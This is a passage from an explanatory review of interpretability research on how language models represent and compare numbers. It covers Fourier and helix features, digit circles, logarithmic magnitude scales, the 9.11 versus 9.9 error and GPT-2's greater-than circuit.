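| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the actual activation, even though it has to follow a fixed formula, unlike PCA, which can choose its directions from the data. The fit also worked for numbers left out of the regression and failed when the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

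PCA did better than the helix on division, multiplication and the small equation, which suggests that the activations contain something these tasks require that the helix doesn't capture. The circles alone do nearly as well as the full helix on every task, so the line contributes little.

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10, and they say they are wary of long periods in their Fourier analysis. The spike at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361, though the patching results independently support that period. The helix covers only numbers below 100. In GPT-J, the first PCA direction breaks sharply at 100, as if three-digit numbers were in a different region.

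Both teams think models use circles because circles tolerate noise. A 1% error turns 120 into 121 on a number line, but when each digit has its own circle, the same error is too small to change any digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding along the best-fitting straight line through GPT-J's representations of numbers. The line fit almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but for sums below 100, adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

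### Reading exact values from embeddings

If models store numbers as sine and cosine waves, a probe that assumes numbers lie along a line will underestimate how precisely they are stored. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) built a probe from sines and cosines and applied it to the input embeddings of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, which have one token for each integer from 0 to 999.

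Because each number has only one embedding, the probe has to identify numbers that were not in its training data. It uses a fixed table of sines and cosines of many periods for every integer. During training, it learns to map embeddings and table rows into a shared 100-dimensional space. Given a new embedding, it picks whichever of the 1,000 integers has the best-matching row. The researchers split the numbers into 20 parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the others.

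The probe recovered exact values almost perfectly in nearly every model and beat probes based on a straight line, a logarithm or binary digits. It got nothing right on random vectors or on embeddings in shuffled order. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports a similar advantage for sinusoidal probes in the later layers of six models from three families.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception, as the probe did poorly on it and its embeddings showed little sign of a sinusoidal pattern. Yet it got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so a model can calculate well without sinusoidal embeddings. It may build periodic features in later layers or represent numbers in some other form.

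Kadlčík and colleagues also tried to repair the embeddings that the probe misread. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, these were the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting them until the probe read them correctly cut the error rate on additions involving these numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. The test covered only four tokens, so it is weak evidence that the waves help the model.

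### Spikes without usable remainders

In *Convergent Evolution*, Zhou, Fu, their 2024 co-authors and Mikhail Belkin later questioned what a Fourier spike proves. They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer language models such as Mamba, and the older GloVe and FastText word embeddings. Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same spikes. People write round numbers more often than others, so the counts rise and fall with the last digit.

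A list of counts can't be used to do arithmetic, so the researchers added a stricter test, in which they trained a linear probe to read the remainder n mod T from a number's embedding. They scored the probe with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy. With ten possible remainders, guessing is right 10% of the time, so an accuracy of 55% gives a κ of 50.

They prove that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for passing this test. Suppose the numbers are sorted into ten groups by last digit. If the embeddings have no wave that repeats every ten numbers, all ten groups have the same average vector, so the probe cannot separate them. If there is such a wave, the averages differ, but the members of each group may still be so spread out that the groups overlap, however strong the wave is.

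The proof uses embeddings with a single entry:

e(n) = A × (n mod 10) + B × (n ÷ 10, rounded down)

If A = 5 and B = 0.03, 47 sits at 35.12, 57 at 35.15 and 48 at 40.12. Up to 999, all numbers ending in 7 fall between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 between 40 and 43, so the probe can separate them cleanly. If B is 50 instead, 47, 57 and 48 move to 235, 285 and 240. The numbers now lie in numerical order, so their last digits cycle along the line and no linear probe can get more than 10.9% right. The spike at period 10 stays the same size because it depends only on A.

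The same thing happens in trained networks. The researchers trained models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. A transformer scored 96 for n mod 2 and 85 for n mod 10. Gated DeltaNet, a newer design that reads text through a running memory, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older design that also uses a running memory, stayed at chance on both, even though its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. Its embeddings varied so much within each group that the groups overlapped.

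This makes the spectra in earlier work weaker evidence than they seemed, including those Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024, but it doesn't affect their filtering experiments. Large pretrained models also pass the stricter test. In eight models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, κ was above 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Most of the smaller models also kept this information for numbers split into several tokens. Llama 3 8B, for example, splits 1732 into 173 and 2, but a probe on the last token could read the last two digits of numbers up to 999,999 with a κ of 98.5. The model must therefore carry digits over from earlier tokens.

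### What training contributes

To find out what makes the remainders readable, the researchers behind *Convergent Evolution* kept the transformer fixed and damaged its training data in different ways. The spikes survived every change, but the probe results did not:

| Change to the training data | κ for n mod 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| Each number can interact with at most 7 others | 77.2 |
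| Each number can interact with at most 1 other | 53.0 |
| No number can interact with another | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Text cut into windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from elsewhere | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

Frequencies alone therefore produce the spikes. Remainders are readable only if the model also has access to the words and other numbers that occur near each number. Replacing numbers with a run of numbers from elsewhere keeps natural number sequences but breaks their link to the words. This made the remainders less readable than hiding all numbers from one another did.

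In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically how such co-occurrence can produce waves in simple word embeddings. If the chance that two items occur together depends only on the distance between them, as it might for two dates, the embeddings are sine waves. The longest waves form large loops, and the shorter ones add ripples.

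The architecture and the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights in training, also matter. Adding residual connections to the LSTM, so that each layer adds to a running vector as in a transformer, raised κ for n mod 10 from chance to 39. The transformer scored 85.4 with an optimiser called Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW, but another architecture, Mamba-2, did slightly better with AdamW.

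Models can also learn remainders from arithmetic alone, in a form that probes can read, depending on how the numbers are split into tokens. The researchers trained transformers from random weights on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, using three-digit tokens. With either optimiser, the embeddings developed clear spikes, and probes recovered the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 with near-perfect accuracy. When every number and every sum fitted into one token, the representations differed from run to run and the probes' accuracy stayed near chance.

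The likely reason is that longer sums require the model to wrap around at 1,000. If the last tokens are 700 and 600, the model has to write 300 and carry 1, which is addition mod 1,000. A circular representation suits this, and periods of 2, 5 and 10 fit because they divide 1,000. When a sum fits into a single token, such as 300 + 400 = 700, the model doesn't need to wrap around. In the 2024 experiment, the GPT-2-XL without pretraining developed no spikes, but it had learned only sums that fit into one token, so the tokenization may explain the result just as well as the lack of pretraining.

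In sums written in base 15, the readable remainders were those from dividing by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, there were none. The researchers point out that 10 and 15 are each a product of two numbers with no common factor, so a model can split the problem into two smaller circles, while 16 can't be split this way. This explanation fits their results, but they tried only three bases.

Readable remainders may also help a model learn addition. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on addition, the undamaged one learned much faster than the one trained on randomly drawn numbers. But the random numbers had also removed every other pattern in how numbers are used, so the comparison can't show how much the remainders contributed.

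### Digits, circles and the helix

The digit circles and the helix overlap almost completely. The units-digit circle is the helix's circle with period 10. The tens digit of 47 sits at 144 degrees on its own circle, while 47 sits at 169.2 degrees on the circle with period 100. The difference is 25.2 degrees because each of the 7 units adds 3.6 degrees, and for other numbers it lies between 0 and 32.4 degrees. If we turn the period-100 circle back by 16.2 degrees, the middle of that range, every number lies within 16.2 degrees of the point for its tens digit. Those points are 36 degrees apart, so with little noise, a tens-digit probe would score perfectly on a model that had only the period-100 circle.

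The intervention can't separate the two accounts either. Half a turn on the tens-digit circle changes 375 to 325. Half a turn on the period-100 circle adds 50 to 75 and wraps past 100 to 25, which also gives 325. A test could separate them by checking whether 39 and 40 are close together, as on the smooth circle, or as far apart as the digits 3 and 4. One result of Kantamneni and Tegmark favours the smooth circle in GPT-J. When they fitted the circle without any numbers ending in 3, the activation for 93 landed between those for 89 and 95. On a pure tens-digit circle, 93 and 95 would share a point. Neither team tested the two shapes against each other.

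The accounts therefore mostly describe parts of one structure, in which circles with short periods determine the last digit and circles with longer periods give the rest. DeepSeek-V3's embeddings also contain remainders after division by 7 and 9, which a linear probe can read (κ of 84 and 92) but circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 can't provide. OLMo 2 32B doesn't fit the pattern at all.

The straight line is the least certain part of the helix. For numbers below 100, it partly overlaps with the slowest circle, and the fits without it did nearly as well. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) describes digit circles as the most significant reason to doubt apparent representations of size, because a direction that seems to track a number's size may partly reflect its leading digits.

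## Does a model know how large a number is, and can it compare two?

A model can use circles with short periods to work out that 47 ends in 7, but not that 47 is larger than 38. To compare the two, it needs either a quantity in its activations that grows with the number or a way to compare digits from the left. Several teams have looked for such a quantity and seem to disagree about its scale. One found that models encode values "linearly", another found logarithmic spacing, and a third found that closeness in value was mixed with similarity in spelling.

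These measures can give very different distances for the same pair:

| Pair | Difference | log₂ of the ratio | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 500 and 510 | 10 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 499 and 500 | 1 | 0.003 | 3 |
| 100 and 900 | 800 | 3.17 | 1 |

On a linear scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 500 and 510. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equally far apart, the first pair is 35 times as far apart as the second. Edit distance (Levenshtein distance) ignores value and counts the fewest characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one numeral into the other. It is one for both of these pairs and for 100 and 900, but three for 499 and 500.

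### What "linearly" refers to

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, asked LLaMA-2 and Mistral models for the sum of two numbers and trained linear probes to read those numbers from the residual stream. Because the numbers ranged from two to ten digits, the researchers had the probes predict log₂ of each number. "Linearly" in the title describes the probe, which predicts a logarithmic quantity, so this result doesn't conflict with logarithmic spacing.

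The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer. However, the dataset had equally many problems for each length, so a probe that only counted digits would explain about 99% of the variation in log₂ of the values. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions clustered by length. By layer 10 they followed the actual values closely, and in late layers they became noisier again.

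At every layer, the probes came within 1% of the true number less than half the time, and small neural networks used as probes did no better. The exact digits may still be present in another form, since Levy and Geva's circular probes recovered most numbers up to 2,000 exactly.

Zhu and colleagues also tested which information the model uses to add. They gave Mistral-7B "5678 + 1234" and replaced the activation at a single digit with the one from the same place in 9999. When they patched the "7", the model answered 6932, which is the sum of 5698 and 1234. The patch changed only that digit and did not replace 567 with 999, even though a probe can read 567, the number so far, at that token. Probes could also read the numbers' values at later words in the prompt, but patching those words had almost no effect.

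Another of their interventions did affect the answer's overall size. When they pushed the activation at the last token in layers 14 to 19 along the direction the probe had found for the answer, the model gave a larger answer 73% of the time. Any larger answer counted as a success. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6455 to 12515. The direction influences how large the answer is, but this test doesn't show that it can set an exact value.

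### Spacing along the main axis

A probe is trained to predict a chosen target. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) instead examined the first PCA direction, which doesn't depend on a target. They gave six models prompts in which several numbers each appeared twice with an equals sign between them, and recorded the activation at the last equals sign, just before the model repeated a number. The numbers came from the range 1 to 20 and from narrow bands around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten.

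They then measured the factor by which the gaps grow from one power of ten to the next. On a linear scale, the gap from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the gap from 10 to 100, so the factor is 10. On a logarithmic scale, all the gaps are equal, so the factor is 1. A factor below 1 means stronger compression than on a logarithmic scale.

With PCA, the factor ranged from 0.54 in Pythia-2.8B to 1.33 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is much closer to a logarithmic scale than to a linear one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were only loosely in order along the axis (a rank correlation of 0.41, where 1 is perfect order). AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with partial least squares (PLS), which finds directions that vary together with a target. They used the plain numbers as the target, and the factor rose in every model, to between 1.15 and 14.87. The apparent scale can therefore depend heavily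 on the method.

Length is again a possible confound, because larger numbers have more digits. To control for it, AlQuabeh and colleagues tested the models on random letter strings of the same lengths. In most models the letters formed a less orderly line than the numbers, and in all models the main axis explained less of the variation. But in Pythia the results for letters and numbers were nearly the same, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.94 and factors of 0.53 and 0.54. Part of the apparent number line may therefore reflect string length. The sample also contained no numbers between 120 and 981, so it can't show how far apart the models place 500 and 510.

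### When spelling counts

Researchers can also ask a model directly how close two numbers are, which works even for closed models. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, had six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then tested how well logarithmic distance and edit distance predicted the ratings. These are the shares of variation explained, averaged over the models:

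| Prompt | Both distances | Logarithmic only | Edit distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 73% | 61% | 21% |
| Numbers marked as integers, int() | 72% | 65% | 16% |
| Numbers marked as text, str() | 62% | 41% | 31% |

Replacing logarithmic distance with the plain difference lowered the combined figure for the first row from 73% to 57%. So when models rate numbers by value, they treat 10 and 20 as further apart than 500 and 510. Spelling had some influence even when the prompt marked the numbers as integers.

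The question "how similar are the two numbers" is ambiguous, and a person might also say that 100 and 900 look alike. Marjieh and colleagues therefore built a task with a right answer, in which the model must pick which of two test tubes is closer to a target concentration of a compound. If the target is 331 and the options are 231 and 357, the second is closer in value (26 away instead of 100), but the first differs in only one digit. Marjieh and colleagues report that the bias towards similar spelling led to wrong choices here too.

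Spelling influenced the ratings more when numbers were written in an unfamiliar notation. For Llama 3.1 70B, edit distance alone explained 11% of the variation in ratings for ordinary numbers and 37% for numbers in base 4, while the share explained by logarithmic distance fell from 78% to 34%.

In Llama 3.1, 231 and 331 are unrelated entries in the vocabulary, so the model must have learned that they share digits. This information may come from the digit circles, since the two numbers occupy the same points on the circles for tens and units. Marjieh and colleagues trained linear probes for both kinds of distance on Llama 3.1 8B and conclude that its activations also mix the two.

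### Weber's law

Weber's law, from the psychology of perception, states that the smallest difference people can notice grows in proportion to the quantity. If someone can only just tell 10 from 12, the closest larger number they can tell from 50 is about 60. The ratio of the difference to the starting quantity, here 20%, is called the Weber fraction. A logarithmic scale that is equally blurred everywhere would produce this pattern.

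In the March 2026 preprint *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli tested whether language models represent magnitudes in line with Weber's law. He planned to study Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and added Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct after registering his plan. All three models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

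Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity" and averaged each number's activations over the sentences. He measured the distance between the averaged activations for each of the 325 pairs of numbers, then checked whether these distances followed the difference between the numbers, the difference between their logarithms or something in between. He did the same for 19 durations, from a second to a year, and 14 lengths, from a metre to 1,000 kilometres.

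Logarithmic distance fit better than linear distance in every layer of the second half of each model tested. In Llama's best layers, it explained 83 to 88% of the variation for numbers, against 14 to 32% for linear distance. The fit was looser in Qwen, at up to 54% in most of the layers tested. Log-magnitude accounted for 55 to 63% of the variation and the number of digits for 8 to 15%, so length was not the main factor, at least in this sample.

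Cacioli presents this as resolving a conflict. He says AlQuabeh and colleagues were right about the overall shape, and the linear probes of Zhu and colleagues worked because a smooth curve looks straight over short stretches. But the conflict was smaller than he suggests. He writes that those probes fitted linear targets better than logarithmic ones, while Zhu and colleagues state that they used log₂ in all their experiments.

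His results are not evidence against the digit circles either. He planned to look for periodic patterns only if the three scales fitted poorly, and they never did. The numbers he tested were also unsuited to finding such patterns, because all those above 9 except 15 end in 0. A model could easily have both a logarithmic axis for rough size and circles for the digits, and testing mostly round numbers would reveal only the axis.

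Cacioli suggests that the logarithmic shape comes from the training text. In 500,000 web documents, small integers were much more common than large ones. A system that represents the most frequent numbers most precisely should end up with a roughly logarithmic scale. However, this evidence is correlational, because he didn't train models on text with different number frequencies.

### Logarithmic spacing without good comparisons

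Cacioli then tested whether the models could use this information by asking them to choose the larger of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 75% when the larger quantity was 1.05 times the smaller, and rose to 89% when it was three times the smaller. This gives a Weber fraction of 0.20, in the usual human range, although the confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36. Qwen showed a similar pattern with an even wider interval. Mistral did almost as well as Llama overall, but its accuracy followed the difference between the quantities rather than their ratio.

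With plain digits, Llama and Qwen were almost perfect, while Mistral scored 50% because it favoured one answer position. Cacioli concludes that Mistral has the representation but can't use it to answer. That seems too strong, since Mistral and Llama both got over 97% right on the digit comparisons he used for his interventions. Mistral's failure probably has more to do with the form of the question.

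Llama and Mistral performed at chance on questions about durations and lengths, even though their activations were logarithmically spaced. These questions mixed units, as in "200 days" and "1 year", so they also tested conversion. The activations for two different durations in the same unit were more alike than those for the same duration in different units. Cacioli's registered plan called for a single-unit version in this case, but he didn't run it.

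Finally, he pushed activations along the direction that best predicted log-magnitude and measured how much the model's choice changed. In layer 5 of Llama, the push shifted the probability by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as pushes in random directions. In layer 23, where the spacing was closest to logarithmic, the push had little more effect than a random one. Mistral showed a similar but weaker contrast between early and late layers.

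Timing may explain this. Zhu and colleagues found that patching the number tokens in Mistral changed the answer a great deal before layer 14 but hardly at all after layer 20, where the last token mattered instead. A late layer can therefore hold a well-ordered record of numbers that the model has already used. Cacioli's intervention is also rough, because he fitted a direction in 4,096 dimensions to only 26 numbers, and many other directions would have fitted equally well. Late layers may use magnitude in a way that no single direction captures.

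### Comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580

Reading a number's size and comparing two numbers are separate tasks. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) studied both in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, using questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?". In these questions, one number is in scientific notation and the other in ordinary notation, so comparing the digits from the left doesn't work. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models they tested always answered correctly.

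They first trained linear probes to predict log₂ of each number from the activation at its last token. The best layer of Mistral-7B gave a median error of 2.3% across ordinary decimals and scientific notation. On numbers in scientific papers, the median error was 19%. The 2.3% depends on training with both notations. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation (R² fell to 0.56), and one trained only on scientific notation did even worse on ordinary decimals (0.34). A direction found with one notation therefore may not be the right one for the other.

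An error of 2.3% is already too large for the example. 5.7 × 10² is 570, so the two values to compare are

log₂ 570 ≈ 9.155 and log₂ 580 ≈ 9.180.

The log₂ values of 580 and 570 differ by about 0.025, while an error of 2.3% moves a prediction by 0.033. When Yuchi and colleagues compared pairs of numbers by their predicted sizes, accuracy began to drop once the numbers were within a factor of two of each other. Accuracy was no better than chance below a log₂ ratio of 0.2, where one number is at most 15% larger than the other. 580 is only about 2% larger than 570.

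Besides these two approximate sizes, the models' activations contain information about which number is larger. Yuchi and colleagues trained another linear probe on the last token of the question to predict which number was larger, and it was right in 93.5 to 98.9% of cases, depending on the model. In four of the seven open models, the probe did much better on close pairs than comparing the predicted sizes did, which suggests that these models compare the numbers in some way. Hanna and colleagues traced the components responsible in GPT-2's year sentences, but Yuchi and colleagues didn't do this for their models.

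Yet when the same models had to answer in words after seeing one worked example, they were right only 50 to 70% of the time. GPT-4.1 reached 94.19%. The last two columns of this table give the accuracy of the models' answers after two kinds of fine-tuning:

| Model | Answers | Comparison probe | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.1% | – | – | – |
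| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |

Part of the gap between the first two columns comes from the prompt. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always named the second number, and the correct answer in the worked example was also second. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in the example, Llama-2 switched to naming the first, so it was copying the answer's position rather than comparing the numbers. More examples helped every model, but there was little further gain after about five. On pairs with a log₂ ratio below 0.1, such as 570 and 580, the small models still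 answered at about chance, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini got 75 to 85% right.

The probes also had the advantage of learning from 8,000 labelled pairs, while the models saw one example. Fine-tuning the models on the same pairs raised their average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, close to the probes' average of 96.4%. The models could therefore use the information in their activations to answer, but only after training on the task.

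In the second kind of fine-tuning, Yuchi and colleagues trained the model and a comparison probe together. They added the probe's error, with a small weight, to the usual loss, so that training also favoured activations from which a linear probe could read the result. This raised the average by another 3.2 percentage points, to 94.8%. In Mistral and the two Qwen-based models, it removed more than two thirds of the errors left by ordinary fine-tuning, but Llama-3.1 did slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.

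The experiment only partly supports Yuchi and colleagues' conclusion that better internal knowledge leads to better answers. The added loss also gives the model a second training signal about which number is larger, and that alone might help. Adding the error of the size probes instead brought no benefit, perhaps because those probes were already accurate on this data. The researchers never changed a trained model's activations during a comparison, so it is unclear whether the model's answer depends on what the probe reads.

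### Sizes that aren't in the prompt

Models also have to recall numeric facts, such as a person's year of birth or a country's population. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used PLS to find a small set of directions in the activations that predict the number a model will give for such a property. When they patched activations along one direction at a time, the model's answer changed accordingly in every model they examined. "Monotonic" means that the number keeps rising, or keeps falling, as the activation moves along the direction, though not necessarily in even steps.

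The patches often had large side effects on other numeric properties, so some directions may represent "a larger number" in general rather than a later birth year. In the largest model, the intended effect was strong and the side effects were smaller. Heinzerling and Inui take this as evidence that some directions are specific to one property, but they leave open what exactly the directions encode.

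In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) used the same two techniques to study how models compare such properties. They argue that models make these comparisons within linear subspaces, which are small sets of directions. AlQuabeh, a co-author of that paper, and his colleagues later cautioned that these methods examine small changes in activation. A logarithmic scale looks straight over a short range, so the interventions can't show which scale the model uses.

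How well a numerical property can be read from a model depends on both the model and the property. AlQuabeh and colleagues asked two Llama models for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of places, and kept only the correct answers. The order of the birth years was fairly clear in the 8-billion-parameter model (rank correlation 0.84) but absent in the 1-billion-parameter model (0.03). For populations, the correlations were 0.63 in the larger model and 0.62 in the smaller one. AlQuabeh and colleagues suggest that populations are harder to represent consistently because the figures change over time and texts often round them.

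### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.9

In 2024, several chatbots drew attention for answering that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The log₂ ratio of the two numbers is about 0.12, smaller than the ratio at which Yuchi and colleagues' size probes stopped working, so a rough estimate of size may not be enough to compare them. A model that compares digits has to treat the 9 after the point as nine tenths and the 11 as eleven hundredths.

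Tokenisation is a common explanation for the error of judging 9.11 larger than 9.9. In the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) argues that the tokeniser splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", and that the model then compares 11 with 9, but Ni doesn't test this. A direct test would compare otherwise identical models with and without a token for "11". A model with single-digit tokenisation never sees that token, although it could still learn to read the two digits as eleven.

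Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gave a different explanation in October 2024. Using a tool that attaches descriptions to neurons, it found that questions of this kind activated neurons in Llama 3.1 8B associated with Bible verses and with the September 11 attacks. Switching off the Bible-verse neurons helped the model answer correctly. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9, and software versions and numbered sections follow the same order.

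This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the token explanation because it includes an intervention, but it covers only one small model and a narrow set of questions. Another language model wrote the descriptions of the neurons, and a neuron that responds to Bible verses may also respond to many other things. Switching off such a neuron shows that it contributed to the error, but not that the model was treating the numbers as verses. The two explanations are also compatible, since processing "11" as a unit would make it easier for a model to order the numbers like verses.

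Ni writes as if leading models still make this mistake, but gives no results for comparing 9.11 with 9.9. He tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, all since succeeded by newer models, on the tasks of Number Cookbook, which include comparing decimals. Claude kept scoring above 90% on decimal comparison at greater lengths than the other two did. Every model did better at tasks such as comparing, converting and rounding numbers than at calculation, by about 19 percentage points on shorter numbers and 27 on longer ones. These scores come from tasks with many random numbers, so they can't show how often a model still gets 9.11 and 9.9 wrong.

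## How does GPT-2 choose a year later than the one it was given?

Probes can read from a model's activations which of two numbers is larger, but they don't identify the components that make the comparison. Hanna and colleagues traced these components in GPT-2 small for sentences like the one about the war of 1732. Other researchers have since searched for the same circuit with automated methods and in other models.

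### The sentences and the two scores

All the prompts follow one template:

The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX

Here XX is the century, from 11 to 17, and YY is the last two digits of the start year, from 02 to 98. The noun is one of 120 that name something with a duration, such as "dynasty" or "voyage".

GPT-2's tokenizer encodes some years, such as 1700, as a single token, so the model would not be expected to predict "00" after "17". Hanna and colleagues therefore excluded all such years. They also excluded the lowest and highest remaining start year in each century, so that each prompt has at least one right and one wrong ending that could occur in normal text.

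They scored the model in two ways, where p(y) is the probability of the ending y:

probability difference = sum of p(y) for all y > YY − sum of p(y) for all y ≤ YY

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

Both scores run from −1 to 1. A model that always output 99 would have a perfect probability difference without using the start year. Its cutoff sharpness would usually be zero because, for the start year 1732, it would assign no probability to 33 or 31.

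On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2's probability difference was 81.7%, the score mentioned earlier, and its cutoff sharpness was 6.0%. If all the probability went to two-digit endings, a difference of 81.7% would mean about 91% for later years and 9% for the rest. Cutoff sharpness can be low even when the cutoff is clear, because the model spreads its probability over many years. If it divided 91% evenly among the next 15 years, each would get about 6%.

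GPT-2 assigned the highest probability to a year later than the start year every time. Probabilities dropped 15 to 20 years after the start year, which probably reflects how long wars and dynasties tend to last in the training text.

### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Hanna and colleagues used path patching with a second version of each prompt, in which the start year ends in 01. A component that receives "1701" should raise the probability of all endings from 02 upwards. If the war in the original prompt began in 1732, these include wrong endings such as 10 and 20. A connection therefore matters if the probability difference falls when only that connection carries the 01 input.

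They started by patching the direct contribution of each attention head and MLP to the logits at the last token. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 (head 1 of layer 9, counting from 0) had the largest effects.

Next, the researchers looked for the components that feed these MLPs. MLP 11 depends mostly on MLPs 8, 9 and 10. MLP 10 affects the answer both directly and through MLP 11, so they patched both paths at once and found that it depends mainly on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 depends on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 depends on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

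The main circuit thus has seven heads and four MLPs. A longer version, which starts from the input tokens, also includes MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in the first layer. These process the token "32" at its own position before the later heads copy information from it.

### How "32" becomes 33 and above

At the last token, the heads in the circuit attend to the last two digits of the start year. According to the logit lens, their output raises the logit of those digits more than that of any other token. For a war that began in 1732, the heads therefore write "32" into the residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction. This output alone would favour the answer "32", which isn't later than the start year.

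The MLPs then shift the scores towards later years. The last two columns show how much performance falls when only the direct path to the logits, or only the path through later MLPs, carries the 01 input:

| MLP | Pattern in the logit lens | Direct path | Through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Follows the start year, without favouring later years | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Raises years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
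| 10 | Raises years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Raises roughly the first 50 years after the start year | – | No later MLP |

MLPs 9, 10 and 11 seem to carry out the comparison together, while MLP 8 mostly supplies them with information. The 50-year limit in MLP 11 is not part of the greater-than comparison, since 90 is also greater than 32. The circuit evidently combines number comparison with information about how long events usually last.

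### No single neuron compares the years

Hanna and colleagues then examined the neurons in MLP 10. Each of the 3,072 neurons adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. The start year can therefore change how strongly a neuron raises or lowers its set of endings, but not which endings are in the set. The correct endings begin at 33 for 1732 and at 72 for 1771, so no single neuron can produce both patterns.

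Several neurons together can approximate a greater-than comparison. Suppose one neuron is active for start years of 20 or later and adds 1 to the logits of all endings above 20, and two others do the same with thresholds of 40 and 60. A start year of 45 activates the first two, so endings above 40 gain 2, those from 21 to 40 gain 1, and the rest gain nothing. With a start year of 65, all three are active and the highest scores begin at 61. A few wrong endings are still favoured, such as 41 to 45 when the start year is 45, but neurons with other thresholds would make the comparison more precise.

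When the researchers patched the neurons one at a time, most had almost no effect. Of the ten most important, one raises the scores of late endings whatever the start year is, another lowers the scores of all endings when the start year falls in roughly the last ten years of the century, and a third is inactive for start years between about 10 and 50. Added together, the ten produce an imperfect greater-than operation. When the top 100 or 200 are added together, the scores consistently rise immediately after the start year.

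*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) offers a simpler description of MLP 10. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP using hidden units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. The three features that varied most between start years each responded to years in a certain range and made the endings after that range more likely, much like the invented neurons above. They received the start year through head 9.1, as in the original circuit.

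A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while it took many more neurons to reach the same level. But performance dropped sharply when the 24th feature, which raises all year endings about equally, was added, and the transcoder never fully matched the original. The neat ranges may therefore come partly from the transcoder rather than from GPT-2 itself.

### Testing the circuit

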